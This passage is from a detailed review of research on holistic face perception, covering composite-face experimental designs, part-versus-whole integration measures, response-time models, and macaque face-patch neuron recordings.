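Tanaka and Farah concluded that the representation people use to recognise a face "is not composed of the faces' parts" (quoted in Behrmann, Richler and colleagues, 2015). Such a whole-face template is "holistic" in the most demanding sense of the word.

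### Composite faces

Young, Hellawell and Hay introduced the composite task in 1987. They joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name one of the halves. People took longer when the halves lined up than when one was shifted sideways (Murphy, Gray and Cook, 2017, *The Composite Face Illusion*). Alignment made little difference when the pictures were upside down, even though the aligned halves still touched, so contact between the halves cannot explain the delay.

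Quinn, Burton and Andrews (2025), in *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, ran a similar test with 64 students, joining half of a famous face to half of an unfamiliar one. The students judged whether the top half was familiar. They were right 90.8% of the time with aligned halves and 94.3% with misaligned ones, and their correct answers took 0.85 and 0.83 seconds respectively. Faces split into left and right halves produced an effect of similar size.

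These differences are reliable but small. The famous half was at the top in 50% of the composites, so someone who saw only an indivisible whole would have had to guess. The students evidently had access to the halves, even though the halves interfered with each other.

### The partial and complete designs

Most later studies use strangers' faces. Participants see two composites, usually one after the other, and say whether the target halves (the tops, for example) are the same, while ignoring the other halves. Four kinds of trial are possible.

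| Target halves | Other halves | Trial type | Included in the partial design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Congruent | No |
| Same | Different | Incongruent | Yes |
| Different | Different | Congruent | Yes |
| Different | Same | Incongruent | No |

Researchers who use the partial design usually measure how much accuracy on the "same" trials drops when the halves are aligned. The complete design includes all four kinds of trial. Its basic measure is the congruency effect, which is how much better people do when both halves have the same correct answer. Someone who completely ignored the other half would show no effect. Researchers then check whether the effect is larger for aligned faces than for misaligned ones, which is the congruency-by-alignment interaction.

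The choice of design matters because participants may lean towards one answer. To separate this response bias from the ability to tell faces apart, researchers use a measure called d′:

d′ = z("same" answers on same trials) − z("same" answers on different trials)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2. Suppose that with misaligned faces a participant answers "same" on 84% of the "same" trials and 16% of the "different" trials. With aligned faces the participant becomes more reluctant to answer "same", and the figures fall to 50% and 2%. In both cases d′ is about 2, so the participant tells faces apart equally well. But accuracy on the "same" trials drops by 34 percentage points, which would count as a large composite effect in the partial design.

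Three out of every four pairs of halves in the partial design differ, which might bias people toward answering "different". Murphy and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing participants' beliefs about the task shifted their response bias. This shift distorted the composite effect in the partial design but not in the complete one.

Bruno Rossion, a prominent defender of whole-face encoding, objects that the complete design's two extra kinds of trial may measure a general conflict between competing answers rather than how people see faces. Researchers using the design have found composite effects for unfamiliar Chinese characters, which supports his objection. Piepers and Robbins add that the design can make even misaligned novel objects look holistic. Comparing aligned with misaligned faces reduces this problem, because a general conflict should affect both equally.

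Response bias may also be part of what Rossion wants to measure. Meinhardt, Meinhardt-Injac and Persike (2014), in *The complete design in the composite face paradigm*, imagine an observer who sees only fused wholes. On every incongruent trial one half differs, so the wholes differ, and this observer would tend to answer "different", with no such bias on congruent trials. People who matched faces without feedback showed this pattern. Feedback weakened the congruency effect and led people to avoid the bias, while pictures of watches produced little or no congruency effect. A bias towards "different" can come from a guessing habit or from fused halves, and we cannot tell which from the "same" trials alone.

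### A worked case

Jin, Ji and colleagues (2024) used the complete design in *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing*. Thirty-two students each completed 640 trials. In each trial, they saw a face for a fifth of a second, then a mask, then a second face with a bracket marking the half to compare. The table gives the differences in d′.

| Difference in d′ | Top half is the target | Bottom half is the target |
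|---|---|---|
| Congruency effect, aligned faces | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| Congruency-by-alignment interaction | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Effect of alignment on congruent trials | +0.44 | +0.30 |
| Effect of alignment on incongruent trials | −0.56 | +0.03 |

For top halves, the congruency effect was 1.71 with aligned faces and about 0.71 with misaligned ones, so the interaction was 1.00. Alignment improved performance on congruent trials, where judging by the bottom half would give the right answer, and reduced it on incongruent trials, where doing so would give the wrong one. For bottom halves, alignment improved performance on congruent trials but did not measurably reduce it on incongruent ones.

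In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues changed how often each half was the target. Interference occurred for top halves whether they were the target on 25% or 75% of trials, but never for bottom halves. Alignment improved response times more for whichever half was the target less often. Jin and colleagues conclude that facilitation and interference are partly separate. They suggest that the part-whole task measures mostly facilitation and the partial composite task mostly interference, which would explain why people's scores on the two tasks often don't correlate.

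The two composite designs may not measure the same thing either. Wang, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of the Vanderbilt Holistic Face Processing Test*, report a correlation of 0.27 between the two designs' effect sizes across 27 studies, which was not statistically significant. With so few studies, the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. Individual scores on the composite task are also noisy. Their internal consistency is often only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

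Researchers still use both designs. *Persistent task-specific impairment of holistic face processing in acquired prosopagnosia* (2025) uses the partial design, while *Investigating the effects of continuous theta-burst stimulation over the posterior parietal cortex* (2026) uses the complete design and reports congruency effects by alignment.

### Comparing a whole with the sum of its parts

If people encode faces as wholes, a complete face should be easier to recognise than we would predict from how well people recognise its separate parts. Gold, Mundy and Tjan (2012) measured this in *The Perception of a Face Is No More Than the Sum of Its Parts*. They showed six faces through small soft-edged windows over the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth, either all four together or one at a time. They varied the contrast to find the lowest level at which a person picked the correct face out of the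 six half the time. Sensitivity, S, is one divided by that contrast.

For an observer who combines the parts as well as possible, the squared sensitivities add up. Gold and colleagues therefore defined an integration index:

Φ = S²(all four parts) / [S²(left eye) + S²(right eye) + S²(nose) + S²(mouth)]

Suppose a person's sensitivity to each of the four parts alone is 10. The squares of these sensitivities add up to 400, so combining the parts as well as possible gives a sensitivity of 20 and an index of 1. If the person used information better when seeing the complete face than when seeing the parts separately, sensitivity would be above 20 and the index above 1.

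Five people averaged 0.82, and another five, who saw the parts on a background made by averaging the six faces, averaged 0.84. In the example, that would be a sensitivity of about 18. When ten other people saw the images upside down, the averages fell to 0.51 without the background and 0.61 with it. Turning the images upside down had no overall effect on sensitivity to single parts, so it seems to have made people worse at combining them. Gold and colleagues conclude that arrangement affects how efficiently people use the parts but does not produce a different kind of processing.

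The best possible observer in this test adds up the evidence from each part, so the upright results are close to the additive model's predictions. The samples were small and results varied considerably between individuals, but Gold, Barker and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion for familiar faces in *The perception of a familiar face is no more than the sum*.

The six original faces, however, had almost the same spacing between their parts. Shen and Palmeri (2014), in *The perception of a face can be greater than the sum*, repeated the procedure with faces whose spacing varied as much as it does in real life, and the index rose significantly above 1. With faces that shared one layout, they obtained an index similar to the original. So people gain something from seeing a whole face when spacing varies from face to face. This gain could reflect a holistic code, but the other parts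 may instead help people locate the one they need, or the distances between parts may provide information that no isolated part contains.

Ölander, Muukkonen and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of facial features under memory load*, asked eight people to adjust one face until it matched another, either side by side or from memory. The participants did the same with the eye region alone and the mouth region alone. The researchers then tried to predict each person's precision with whole faces from their precision with the two regions. For six of the eight, models that added memory noise to each region before combining them predicted better than models that added it after. This suggests that people kept information about the separate parts while they remembered the face.

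### Response times and analytic processing

Cheng and Little used drawn faces that varied in the gap between the eyes and the height of the lips. In the complete composite task, 36 people showed the usual congruency-by-alignment interaction. In another test, people's similarity ratings suggested that eye gap and lip height were hard to consider separately. By both measures, people seemed to perceive the faces holistically.

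The main experiment used response times to investigate how people judge faces. Participants learned to sort nine faces into two categories, and a face belonged to the target category only if its eyes were far apart and its lips were close to its nose. In the four target faces, each distance was either close to the category boundary, and so hard to judge, or further away and easy. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard distance takes 500 milliseconds to judge and an easy one takes 300. A person might judge the two distances one at a time, judge both at once and wait for the slower judgment, or pool the evidence from both into a single total, with an easy distance supplying evidence twice as fast as a hard one.

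| Eyes and lips | One at a time | Both at once | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, hard | 1,000 ms | 500 ms | 600 ms |
| Hard, easy | 800 ms | 500 ms | 400 ms |
| Easy, hard | 800 ms | 500 ms | 400 ms |
| Easy, easy | 600 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Contrast | 0 ms | −200 ms | +100 ms |

The contrast is the first response time, minus the two middle ones, plus the last. Apart from a constant factor, it is the interaction from the additive model, applied to response times. Pooling, the strongest form of holism on Cheng and Little's scale, makes it positive. In the middle column, the person judges the two distances independently and still produces a contrast of −200, so an interaction in the measurements does not require an interaction between the parts.

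Eight people completed the experiment, four with aligned faces and four with misaligned ones. Each saw every face 400 times. One person in the aligned group averaged 1,525 milliseconds for the hardest target face, 1,392 and 1,283 for the middle two, and 1,163 for the easiest. The contrast, which is the sum of the hardest and easiest times minus the sum of the middle two, is 13 milliseconds and indistinguishable from zero.

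Two people, one from each group, had positive contrasts that suggested pooling, although Cheng and Little are inconsistent about whether the contrast in the aligned group was statistically significant. Cheng and Little then fitted full models to each person's correct and incorrect response times. A pooling model was not the best fit for anyone. Five people were best described as switching between judging the distances one at a time and judging them simultaneously, and the other three as judging them one at a time with occasional guesses. The typical estimated share of trials judged one at a time was 33% with aligned faces and 99% with misaligned ones. If that difference is real, alignment changes how people divide their attention, and a composite effect can appear without people fusing the halves.

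The experiment had only eight participants, so the groups were too small to compare with confidence. Cheng and Little also mention an earlier experiment in which the composite effect appeared only after 400 milliseconds for easy faces and 1,000 for difficult ones, so their own participants may have answered before holistic processing began. That seems unlikely to be true of all of them, since two of the four people in the aligned group averaged more than 1,100 milliseconds on every target face.

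### The case for whole-face encoding

Rossion defines holistic processing as the simultaneous integration of a face's parts into "a single perceptual representation" (quoted by Jin and colleagues). He regards the composite effect as a visual illusion in which identical top halves look different. In his view, people who answer "different" are reporting what they see, and their failure to ignore the bottom halves is a consequence of the illusion.

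Several findings that Murphy and colleagues review fit this account. A top half looks more attractive or trustworthy when it is aligned with an attractive or trustworthy bottom half, so the effect is not limited to conflicts between "same" and "different" answers. Three-month-old babies seem to recognise familiar eyes less readily when the eyes are aligned with an unfamiliar mouth. Twelve people who could not see during their first months because of cataracts later showed little or no composite effect and matched aligned halves better than people with normal early vision. This suggests that early visual experience shapes how people combine the halves.

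Evidence of part-based processing does not refute every holistic account. Piepers and Robbins think part-based and holistic processing run in parallel. If so, eight sessions of sorting drawn faces by two distances could teach people to rely on the parts, but they could still use a holistic representation to recognise a friend.

However, this defence does not support an indivisible template. Rossion concedes that most of the evidence shows only that the parts of a face are interdependent. A system could fit that description if it had detectors for eyes, mouths and certain combinations of them, or if its detectors for the parts changed each other's responses.

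### Holistic effects without faces

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, tested whether the effects depend on faces. People learned to sort pentagons containing symbols into two groups. In the second-order task, three symbols always had the same layout, with a star at the top, but their spacing varied. The star was near the centre or far from it, and the two lower symbols were close together or far apart. Group 1 contained "long and wide" and "short and narrow" patterns, and group 2 contained the other two combinations.

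This is the matching problem again, with two distances in place of eyes and mouths, so no weighted sum of the distances can separate the groups. In the first-order task, the same three symbols swapped positions, and each symbol appeared equally often in every position in both groups. Adding the outputs of detectors tied to positions cannot separate these groups either, because the total over all the patterns in a group is the same for both.

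The control task used four symbols that appeared in neither of the other tasks. Group 1 contained a copyright sign and a plus-minus sign, and group 2 contained a heart and a wavy equals sign. Each pattern also had one distracting symbol from the other group, and the arrangement of the symbols did not matter.

After 300 practice trials, people did the same tasks with the patterns inverted, misaligned, reduced to parts, or changed by swapping in a new symbol, which Zeng and colleagues called the composite test. Each set of results came from 20 people who had learned the tasks well. All four changes slowed people down in both arrangement tasks. In the control task, inversion and misalignment had no reliable effect, and parts and composites sped people up in the first-order experiment. Accuracy changed less consistently than speed. In the second-order experiment, inversion did not slow people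 reliably more in the arrangement task than in the control task.

Zeng and colleagues then compared the effects with people's ability to recognise faces. Sixty-five people took the tests online, along with the Cambridge Face Memory Test, a standard measure of this ability. In the second-order task, the more the changes slowed people, the better they tended to recognise faces, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.37 for the four effects. In the first-order task, the correlations were close to zero. None of the correlations for the control tasks was significant after correction for multiple tests.

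Finally, the researchers took ResNet-18 networks already trained on photographs and trained 20 on each task. These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. In the networks that had learned either arrangement task, all four changes reduced the probability given to the right group. Accuracy also fell, although not reliably for parts in the first-order task. The networks that had learned the control tasks also got worse with inversion and misalignment, usually by less, but they improved on parts and composites. A drop after inversion or misalignment is weak evidence that a network uses arrangement, since it also occurred in networks whose task did not require it.

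Zeng and colleagues conclude that needing to use arrangement triggers holistic processing, even without faces or years of practice. Half an hour of training was enough to produce the effects. But participants could always solve the control task by adding one point for each group 1 symbol and subtracting one for each group 2 symbol, whereas both arrangement tasks require an interaction. The effects might come from that requirement rather than from arrangement. A control that defined the groups by matching symbols, wherever they appeared, would separate the two explanations.

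Another weakness of the part and composite tests is that removing or replacing a symbol takes away information people need in an arrangement task, but may remove only the distractor in the control task. That could explain why the control networks improved. *Mechanisms of the composite face effect (CFE)* (2026) also reports a less favourable result, in which people showed no composite effect after training on artificial patterns that were variations on a few prototypes.

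### From behaviour to units

Researchers can give a network the composite or inversion test, but its scores are no easier to interpret than people's. A system can show a clear composite effect without any interaction between the halves of a face. For example, suppose a system compares the top halves and the bottom halves of two faces separately, and answers "different" when a weighted sum of the two differences exceeds a threshold. The difference between the top halves has a weight of 1. The difference between the bottom halves, which the system should ignore, has a weight of 0.3 when the halves are aligned and 0.1 when they are not.

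With aligned faces, the average sums for "different" and "same" trials differ by 1.3 on congruent trials and 0.7 on incongruent ones. With misaligned faces, they differ by 1.1 and 0.9. If the noise is constant, the system will show a larger congruency effect for aligned faces, even though each half contributes the same amount whatever the other half is. It would also show equal facilitation and interference. Results for the top halves in Jin and colleagues' first experiment came close to that, but results for the bottom halves did not, so people must be doing something more complicated.

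When parts interact, behaviour does not show which units are responsible. A network could solve the second-order task with one unit that responds to matching distances, with two units that each detect one kind of mismatch, or with hundreds of units that each contribute a little to the answer. All three networks could make the same choices, including the same errors on altered patterns. Zeng and colleagues scored only their networks' outputs, so their results are compatible with any of these arrangements.

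## Recordings from neurons that respond to faces, objects and words

A recording from a single neuron shows directly how it responds to each part of an image and each combination of parts. Most such recordings come from macaques. Their inferotemporal cortex, a large region involved in recognising objects, contains face patches. These are small areas where many neurons respond more to faces than to other things. Visual signals reach the middle patches (including ML) before the anterior patches AM and AF. Neuroscientists generally expected neurons further along this chain to respond to larger and more complex wholes.

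Face patches in macaques are the closest we have to a test of unit-by-unit description in a system that perceives holistically, although researchers disagree about how closely macaques' perception of faces resembles ours.

### The axis code

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described every face with 50 numbers. Half of them record its shape, meaning the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The rest record its appearance, meaning its texture apart from its shape. One simple rule then predicted how strongly a neuron in a face patch would respond to a face. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write the rule as:

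r = c·f + c₀

Here r is the neuron's response, f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is a list of weights and c₀ is a constant. c·f is the weighted sum of the numbers in f. The weights define the neuron's preferred axis, the line through the space of faces along which its response rises fastest.

Suppose a neuron's firing rate depends on only two numbers, eye spacing and skin tone, and both are zero for an average face. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the constant is 20, the neuron fires 20 times a second for the average face. It also fires 20 times a second for a face that scores 4 on spacing and −3 on tone, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Chang and Tsao found this pattern in real neurons, whose responses stayed flat when a face changed at right angles to the neuron's axis, so a single neuron cannot identify a face.

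A population of neurons can determine f, because each neuron supplies one equation and a researcher can solve the equations together. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, which uses the same method, describes this as inverting the transformation from faces to responses. According to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, Chang and Tsao used only 205 neurons, 106 in one patch and 99 in another, to reconstruct the faces that monkeys were looking at. Each recovered number is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, so it corresponds to a direction in the population's activity.

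The rule is additive, since each extra step of eye spacing adds 3 to the response whatever the skin tone, but it can still carry configural information. Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) gives the distance between the eyes as an example of what these neurons encode, and that distance is the position of one eye minus the position of the other. A neuron can therefore be sensitive to the spacing of parts without any interaction between them.

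However, the rule starts from f, which the researchers already knew. The brain has to work out from the image where the eyes and mouth are, and that step could involve any amount of holistic processing.

### Objections to the axis code

In a commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) criticized Chang and Tsao's paper for lacking a null hypothesis. A linear rule with 50 dimensions might fit almost anything, and they asked whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have done any worse. They also regarded the rival theory, that one neuron fires for one person, as a straw man that specialists had never taken seriously.

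Later work from Tsao's laboratory partly answers the worry about fit. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) fitted axes to neurons' responses to faces and found that these axes explained none of the variation in the same neurons' responses to other objects. The linear rule can therefore fail, even in a space with 60 dimensions.

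Rossion and Taubert's other objections are harder to dismiss. Macaques need hundreds of training trials to tell individual monkeys' faces apart, and in several experiments they did no worse when the faces were upside down. Destroying the cortex that contains most of the face patches only slightly affected their recognition of individuals, but it severely impaired their ability to judge where another animal was looking. Successful decoding shows that information is present, but it doesn't show that the animal uses it to recognise faces. A researcher could probably reconstruct spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, and nobody would conclude that the monkey understood them.

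Electrical stimulation is a more direct test of use, but the evidence conflicts. Shi and colleagues cite work in which stimulating face patches distorted perception of faces but not of other objects. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which stimulating face-selective neurons also affected perception of things other than faces.

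### Swapping the parts of faces

Under the axis code, a neuron's weights could all concern the eyes or be spread over the entire face. To test how much of the face neurons depend on, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, cut up photographs of ten monkeys and recombined them into realistic new images. Pairing every monkey's eyes with every monkey's mouth gave 100 inner faces. They made three more sets of 100 by combining inner faces with outer faces, heads with bodies, and monkeys with background scenes.

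The full set, including the isolated parts and with every image in three sizes, had 1,350 pictures. The researchers had to show each picture at least ten times while recording from each neuron, so they used fine wires that could record from the same neuron for one to two weeks. They recorded from four macaques and found 208 face-selective neurons, 80 in AM and 128 in AF.

They then used a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a neuron's responses into shares due to the eyes, the mouth, and the interaction between them. The matching unit, which responds only when the eyes and mouth come from the same individual, would have a large interaction share and zero shares for the eyes and mouth. Three of the paper's examples show that real neurons looked very different.

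| Neuron | Main part | Other part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AM | Eyes, 38% | Mouth, 2% | 2% |
| In AF | Mouth, 47% | Eyes, 1% | 1% |
| In AF | Outer face, 34% | Inner face, 3% | 4% |

Waidmann and colleagues report the AM neuron's interaction as 0.02 (2%) in one place and 0.2% in another. One of these is presumably a mistake, but the interaction is small either way. The shares do not add up to 100% because a neuron's response also varies when the same combination is shown again.

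Most of the 208 neurons followed the same pattern, with one part dominating and very little interaction between parts in any of the four sets of images. Responses to the eyes in an inner face also predicted the size of the response to a full monkey in a scene. For the AM neuron in the table, its responses to the eyes accounted for 92% of the variation in its responses to different full monkeys.

In a further experiment, the researchers pasted monkeys' eyes into pictures of other monkeys. The eyes still dominated the responses of most neurons, even when they took up only 0.3% of the picture. But the researchers classified nine of the 36 neurons tested as tuned to the interaction between the eyes and their surroundings.

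This is good evidence that a list of parts describes most of these neurons well, but the experiment mainly tested different pairings of eyes and mouths. Every combined image was an upright face with its parts in the normal places, and the photographs had been resized to keep the distance between the eyes the same. Shen and Palmeri's experiments suggest that this fixed spacing matters, since their human participants gained more from seeing a whole face when spacing varied.

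### Parts in the middle patches

Responses in the middle patches depend more on the rest of the face. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier study in which face-selective neurons were twice as sensitive to changes in a part when it appeared in a face-like arrangement with other parts. Waidmann and colleagues write that turning faces upside down changes responses in the middle patches but not in the anterior ones. They also write that most middle-patch neurons are susceptible to the Thatcher illusion.

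A doubling of sensitivity is a simple interaction. Suppose widening the eyes by one step adds 2 to a neuron's response when the eyes appear alone and 4 when they are in a face. No fixed contribution from the eyes fits both cases. The label "wide eyes" would still be correct, and adding one rule, "double the effect inside a face", would complete the description.

The stronger holistic effects in the middle patches are surprising if neurons further along the chain are supposed to respond to larger wholes. Waidmann and colleagues point to human brain scans that show a similar pattern, with holistic effects in areas further back and possibly weaker ones in the anterior temporal lobe.

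### Illusory faces

People often see faces in objects such as handbags and frying pans. Sharma and colleagues used photographs of such objects to separate the arrangement of a face from its parts, since an egg yolk that looks like an eye in one picture looks like an egg yolk on its own. They showed eight macaques 100 of these photographs and 100 of similar objects without an illusory face, and recorded from 208 sites in the middle part of the inferotemporal cortex and 163 in the anterior part.

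Sites that responded more to real faces also tended to respond more to illusory ones. To find out why, the researchers cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them. They measured selectivity as the difference between the average responses to the two kinds of picture, in standard deviations. After shuffling, face-selective sites in the middle region kept 37% of their selectivity, and those in the anterior region kept 57%.

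Shuffling the quarters of a picture moves the parts and also breaks up their arrangement, so the researchers also showed each quarter alone in its original place and added the four responses. In the middle region, this sum preserved 78% of the selectivity for whole pictures. The quarters containing the "eyes" preserved 75% by themselves.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that configuration contributes at most 20–25%. This fits the middle region, but in the anterior region the sum of all four quarters preserved only 63%, leaving 37% unexplained. The two anterior "eye" quarters alone preserved more, 78%, possibly because the other two added variability unrelated to the illusory face. Some of the loss is also unrelated to faces, because shuffling also reduced selectivity at sites that did not favour faces.

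People's judgements depended much more on the arrangement. One hundred people rated how easily they could see a face, from 0 to 10. The original pictures averaged 7.2, the shuffled ones 1.8 and the ordinary objects 0.9. Some participants said they had mentally put the shuffled pictures back together. Among those who said they never did, the shuffled pictures did not score reliably higher than the ordinary objects. When people saw only the "eye" quarters, the difference in ratings was 15.5% of the original.

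The researchers also looked for a direction in the activity, a weighted sum of the responses at all the sites, that predicted people's ratings of 200 illusory faces. It explained 2.5% of the variation in ratings for the middle region and 6.7% for the anterior region, while a perfect model could have explained about 61% and 78%. The recorded activity therefore contained little information about people's holistic judgements, at least in a form that a linear readout could use.

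This compares monkeys' neurons with people's reports. Monkeys look longer at illusory faces, but they also like to look at small round things, and nobody knows whether they see the illusion. The recordings also combined the activity of several neurons at each site, which could hide interactions. If one neuron fired more for matching parts and its neighbour fired more for mismatched ones, their combined activity might not change.

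### A code that switches

Shi and colleagues found a stronger reason to doubt that one fixed axis can describe each neuron. They showed three macaques more than 1,000 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. They described every image with 60 numbers from AlexNet, an artificial network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, they fitted one axis to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces.

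If a neuron always used the same axis, its axis for faces should match its axis for other objects. Averaged over the whole response, the two were almost unrelated. When the response was divided into 20-millisecond slices, the two axes agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. The face axis then changed in less than 20 milliseconds. It reversed direction along the two main dimensions of the object space in 62% of neurons in ML and, slightly later, in 57% of neurons in AM. The axis for other objects stayed the same throughout.

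An imaginary neuron shows why a fixed axis fails. Let x be how face-like an image is, according to AlexNet. At first, the neuron's response to every image is 20 + 2x. After 100 milliseconds, its response to faces becomes 20 − 2x, while its response to objects stays the same. A face with x = 4 produces 28 and then 12, and a face with x = 6 produces 32 and then 8. Both average 20, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the neuron does not distinguish between the two faces.

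The same problem affects decoding from the whole population of neurons. Shi and colleagues trained a linear decoder to reconstruct faces from early responses, but it failed completely on late ones. A decoder trained on late responses also failed on early ones.

The early code seems suited to detecting a face and the late one to telling faces apart. After the switch, neurons became sensitive to features that had not affected them before, such as the shape of the chin. The population's activity also became more varied, with 91 dimensions instead of 79 needed to capture 90% of the variation. The late responses identified faces better than the early ones when many neurons were used, but worse when only a few were.

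Some psychologists had proposed that the brain has a face-detection gate, which checks whether an image is a face before processing its details. The switch fits this idea, because neurons could use the early code to detect a face and only then adopt axes for telling faces apart. The effect of wide-set eyes on the late response would then depend on whether the rest of the image made up a face. This dependence is holistic processing in the sense used here.

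Strong activity alone does not trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without faces often activated the neurons more strongly than some faces did, but the axes did not change. Some degraded faces produced weak responses and still triggered the switch. The switch was reliable for human and monkey faces, variable for dogs' faces and weaker for illusory faces. Scrambled faces would test more directly whether the switch depends on the arrangement of parts or on the presence of certain parts.

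The gate may also explain why other experiments found so little interaction. Every combined inner face that Waidmann and colleagues used was complete, so the gate would have been open for all of them and could not have produced an interaction between eyes and mouths. The illusory faces that Sharma and colleagues used may often have failed to open the gate, in which case their results would mostly describe how face-selective neurons encode objects.

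She and colleagues found a similar change for familiar faces. They compared 36 faces that monkeys had seen daily for at least a month, or knew in person, with 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Neurons in AM initially used the same axis for both, but after about 105 milliseconds the axes diverged, so a feature's effect then depended on whether the monkey knew the face.

These results are evidence against giving each neuron one label for all inputs and all times, but they are compatible with Burnston's contextualist decomposition. The imaginary neuron can be described with only two rules, one for faces after 100 milliseconds and one for everything else, or three if familiar faces need their own.

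### Building many objects from a few parts

S. P. Arun, a neuroscientist at the Indian Institute of Science, has developed a more general way to test whether a neuron's response to an object is the sum of contributions from the object's parts. Arun (2022) explains in *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* that showing a part alone can be misleading, because cutting it out creates new edges. The method instead combines a few parts in every possible way and estimates each part's contribution from the responses to all the objects that contain it. If the contributions do not add up to the responses, the errors may reveal a holistic property.

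In *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons*, Pramod and Arun (2017) used this method to study symmetry, which no single part of an object has. They put one of seven shapes at each end of a stem, making 49 objects, seven of them symmetric. They recorded from 180 neurons in two monkeys and modelled each neuron's responses with 15 numbers, one for each shape at each end plus a constant.

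The predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.68. Among the more reliable neurons, the model explained nearly all the variation that was not noise. It worked equally well for symmetric and asymmetric objects, with average errors of 0.093 and 0.096 on a scale where each neuron's largest response was 1. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the model only to asymmetric objects, and it predicted responses to symmetric objects as accurately as responses to other asymmetric ones.

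Symmetric objects nevertheless differed more from one another than asymmetric objects did, because each neuron's responses to the two ends of an object add together. Suppose one neuron responds to shape A, another to B and a third to C, and each fires 4 times a second for each end that has its shape. The object AA produces (8, 0, 0) and BB produces (0, 8, 0), which differ by 16 in total. AB produces (4, 4, 0) and BC produces (0, 4, 4), which differ by only 8, although these objects also have different shapes at both ends. Pramod and Arun compare this to mixing paints, where combining different colours makes the results more alike.

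People's judgements of symmetry fitted this account. The more an object differed from the others, the faster people judged it if it was symmetric, and the slower if it was asymmetric. People may therefore use distinctiveness as a cue to symmetry.

Symmetry is a match between two parts, such as Anna's eyes with Anna's mouth, and no weighted sum of purely additive responses can detect it. Measuring how far an object lies from the others requires a further, nonlinear step. The list of parts explains how these neurons respond, but the judgement of symmetry must depend on later processing.

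### Letters and words

Reading might also involve whole-pattern detection, with neurons for common words or pairs of letters. Katti and Arun (2022), in *A separable neural code in monkey IT enables perfect CAPTCHA decoding*, recorded from 139 neurons in two monkeys looking at strings of two to six characters. A neuron's response to a string was roughly a weighted sum of its responses to the single characters in the same places.

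The correlations were low, averaging 0.11 across 89 neurons and 0.23 among the 21 most reliable, but the neurons were noisy and the researchers showed each string as few as four times. To check whether they could have detected neurons that respond to letter pairs, they simulated some with the same amount of noise. The additive model fitted the simulated neurons noticeably worse than their reliability allowed, but it fitted the real ones about as well as their reliability allowed. If a real neuron had responded unexpectedly to a pair such as "ty", the model's errors should also have been larger for longer strings containing that pair, and they were not.

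The monkeys had not been trained to recognise letters, so these results do not show what happens in a reader's brain. The additive model had no reliable success with a small set of difficult strings in which letters touched or lines crossed them. A product also fitted distortions of single letters slightly better than a sum did. Arun counts products as compositional, but by the definition used here they are interactions, although very orderly ones.

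In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading*, Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) constructed ten artificial neurons instead of recording from real ones. They based these neurons on how long people who could read took to find one letter among many copies of another. Each neuron's response to a string was a weighted sum of its responses to the letters, with a different weight for each position. For example, if a neuron responds 10 to A and 0 to T, and the weights are 0.6 for the first letter and 0.4 for the second, it responds 6 to AT and 4 to TA. It can therefore distinguish the two orders without a detector for either pair.

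The model predicted how easily people could tell one pair of letters from another, with a correlation of 0.85, close to the maximum of 0.90 that the consistency of the data allowed. Its errors were no larger for common pairs than for rare ones. It also helped explain why people can read jumbled words. People took longer to reject PENICL as a non-word than to reject EPNCIL, and in the model PENICL is closer to PENCIL than EPNCIL is.

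By contrast, how quickly people recognised real words depended mainly on how common the words were, which no sum over letters can explain. Brain scans suggested two stages, with one area representing the letters and another comparing the string with stored words. The first area's activity matched people's perception of the strings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. If the two-stage account is right, a part-by-part code feeds a later step that depends on the whole word.

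Arun's method can also uncover holistic properties. Pramod and Arun first used only length and width to model how different rectangles look from each other, and the model made systematic errors. Adding the ratio of length to width as another component removed these errors. But that ratio is an interaction between length and width, so the model became additive again only because the researchers had included the interaction as a component. If they can do this whenever a sum fails, a successful additive model shows less than it seems to about whether the original parts interact.

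### What small interactions leave open

An interaction too small to matter in one neuron can matter in a population. If a match between eyes and mouth raised a neuron's response by a tenth of a standard deviation of its noise, it would explain only about 0.25% of the neuron's variance, much like the smaller figure for Waidmann and colleagues' example neuron. If 400 neurons had such an effect and their noise was independent, the right weighted sum of their responses would separate matches from mismatches by two standard deviations, enough to classify 84% of faces correctly. Real neurons share some of their noise, which would reduce the benefit. It would therefore be useful to test the population for information about combinations, as well as averaging the interaction over single neurons.

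The choice of parts can also hide interactions. The "eyes" in Waidmann and colleagues' images included the brows, the forehead and the surrounding skin, so a neuron that depended on how these fitted together would still have counted as selective for one part.

Electrodes also sample only a tiny share of neurons, and the kinds they record depend on where they are placed. Neurons selective for the mouth were the most common at one site in AF, while those selective for the outer face were at the others. Neurons that combine parts could be concentrated elsewhere, perhaps in the middle patches or in the perirhinal cortex, a nearby area that learns associations between visual components.

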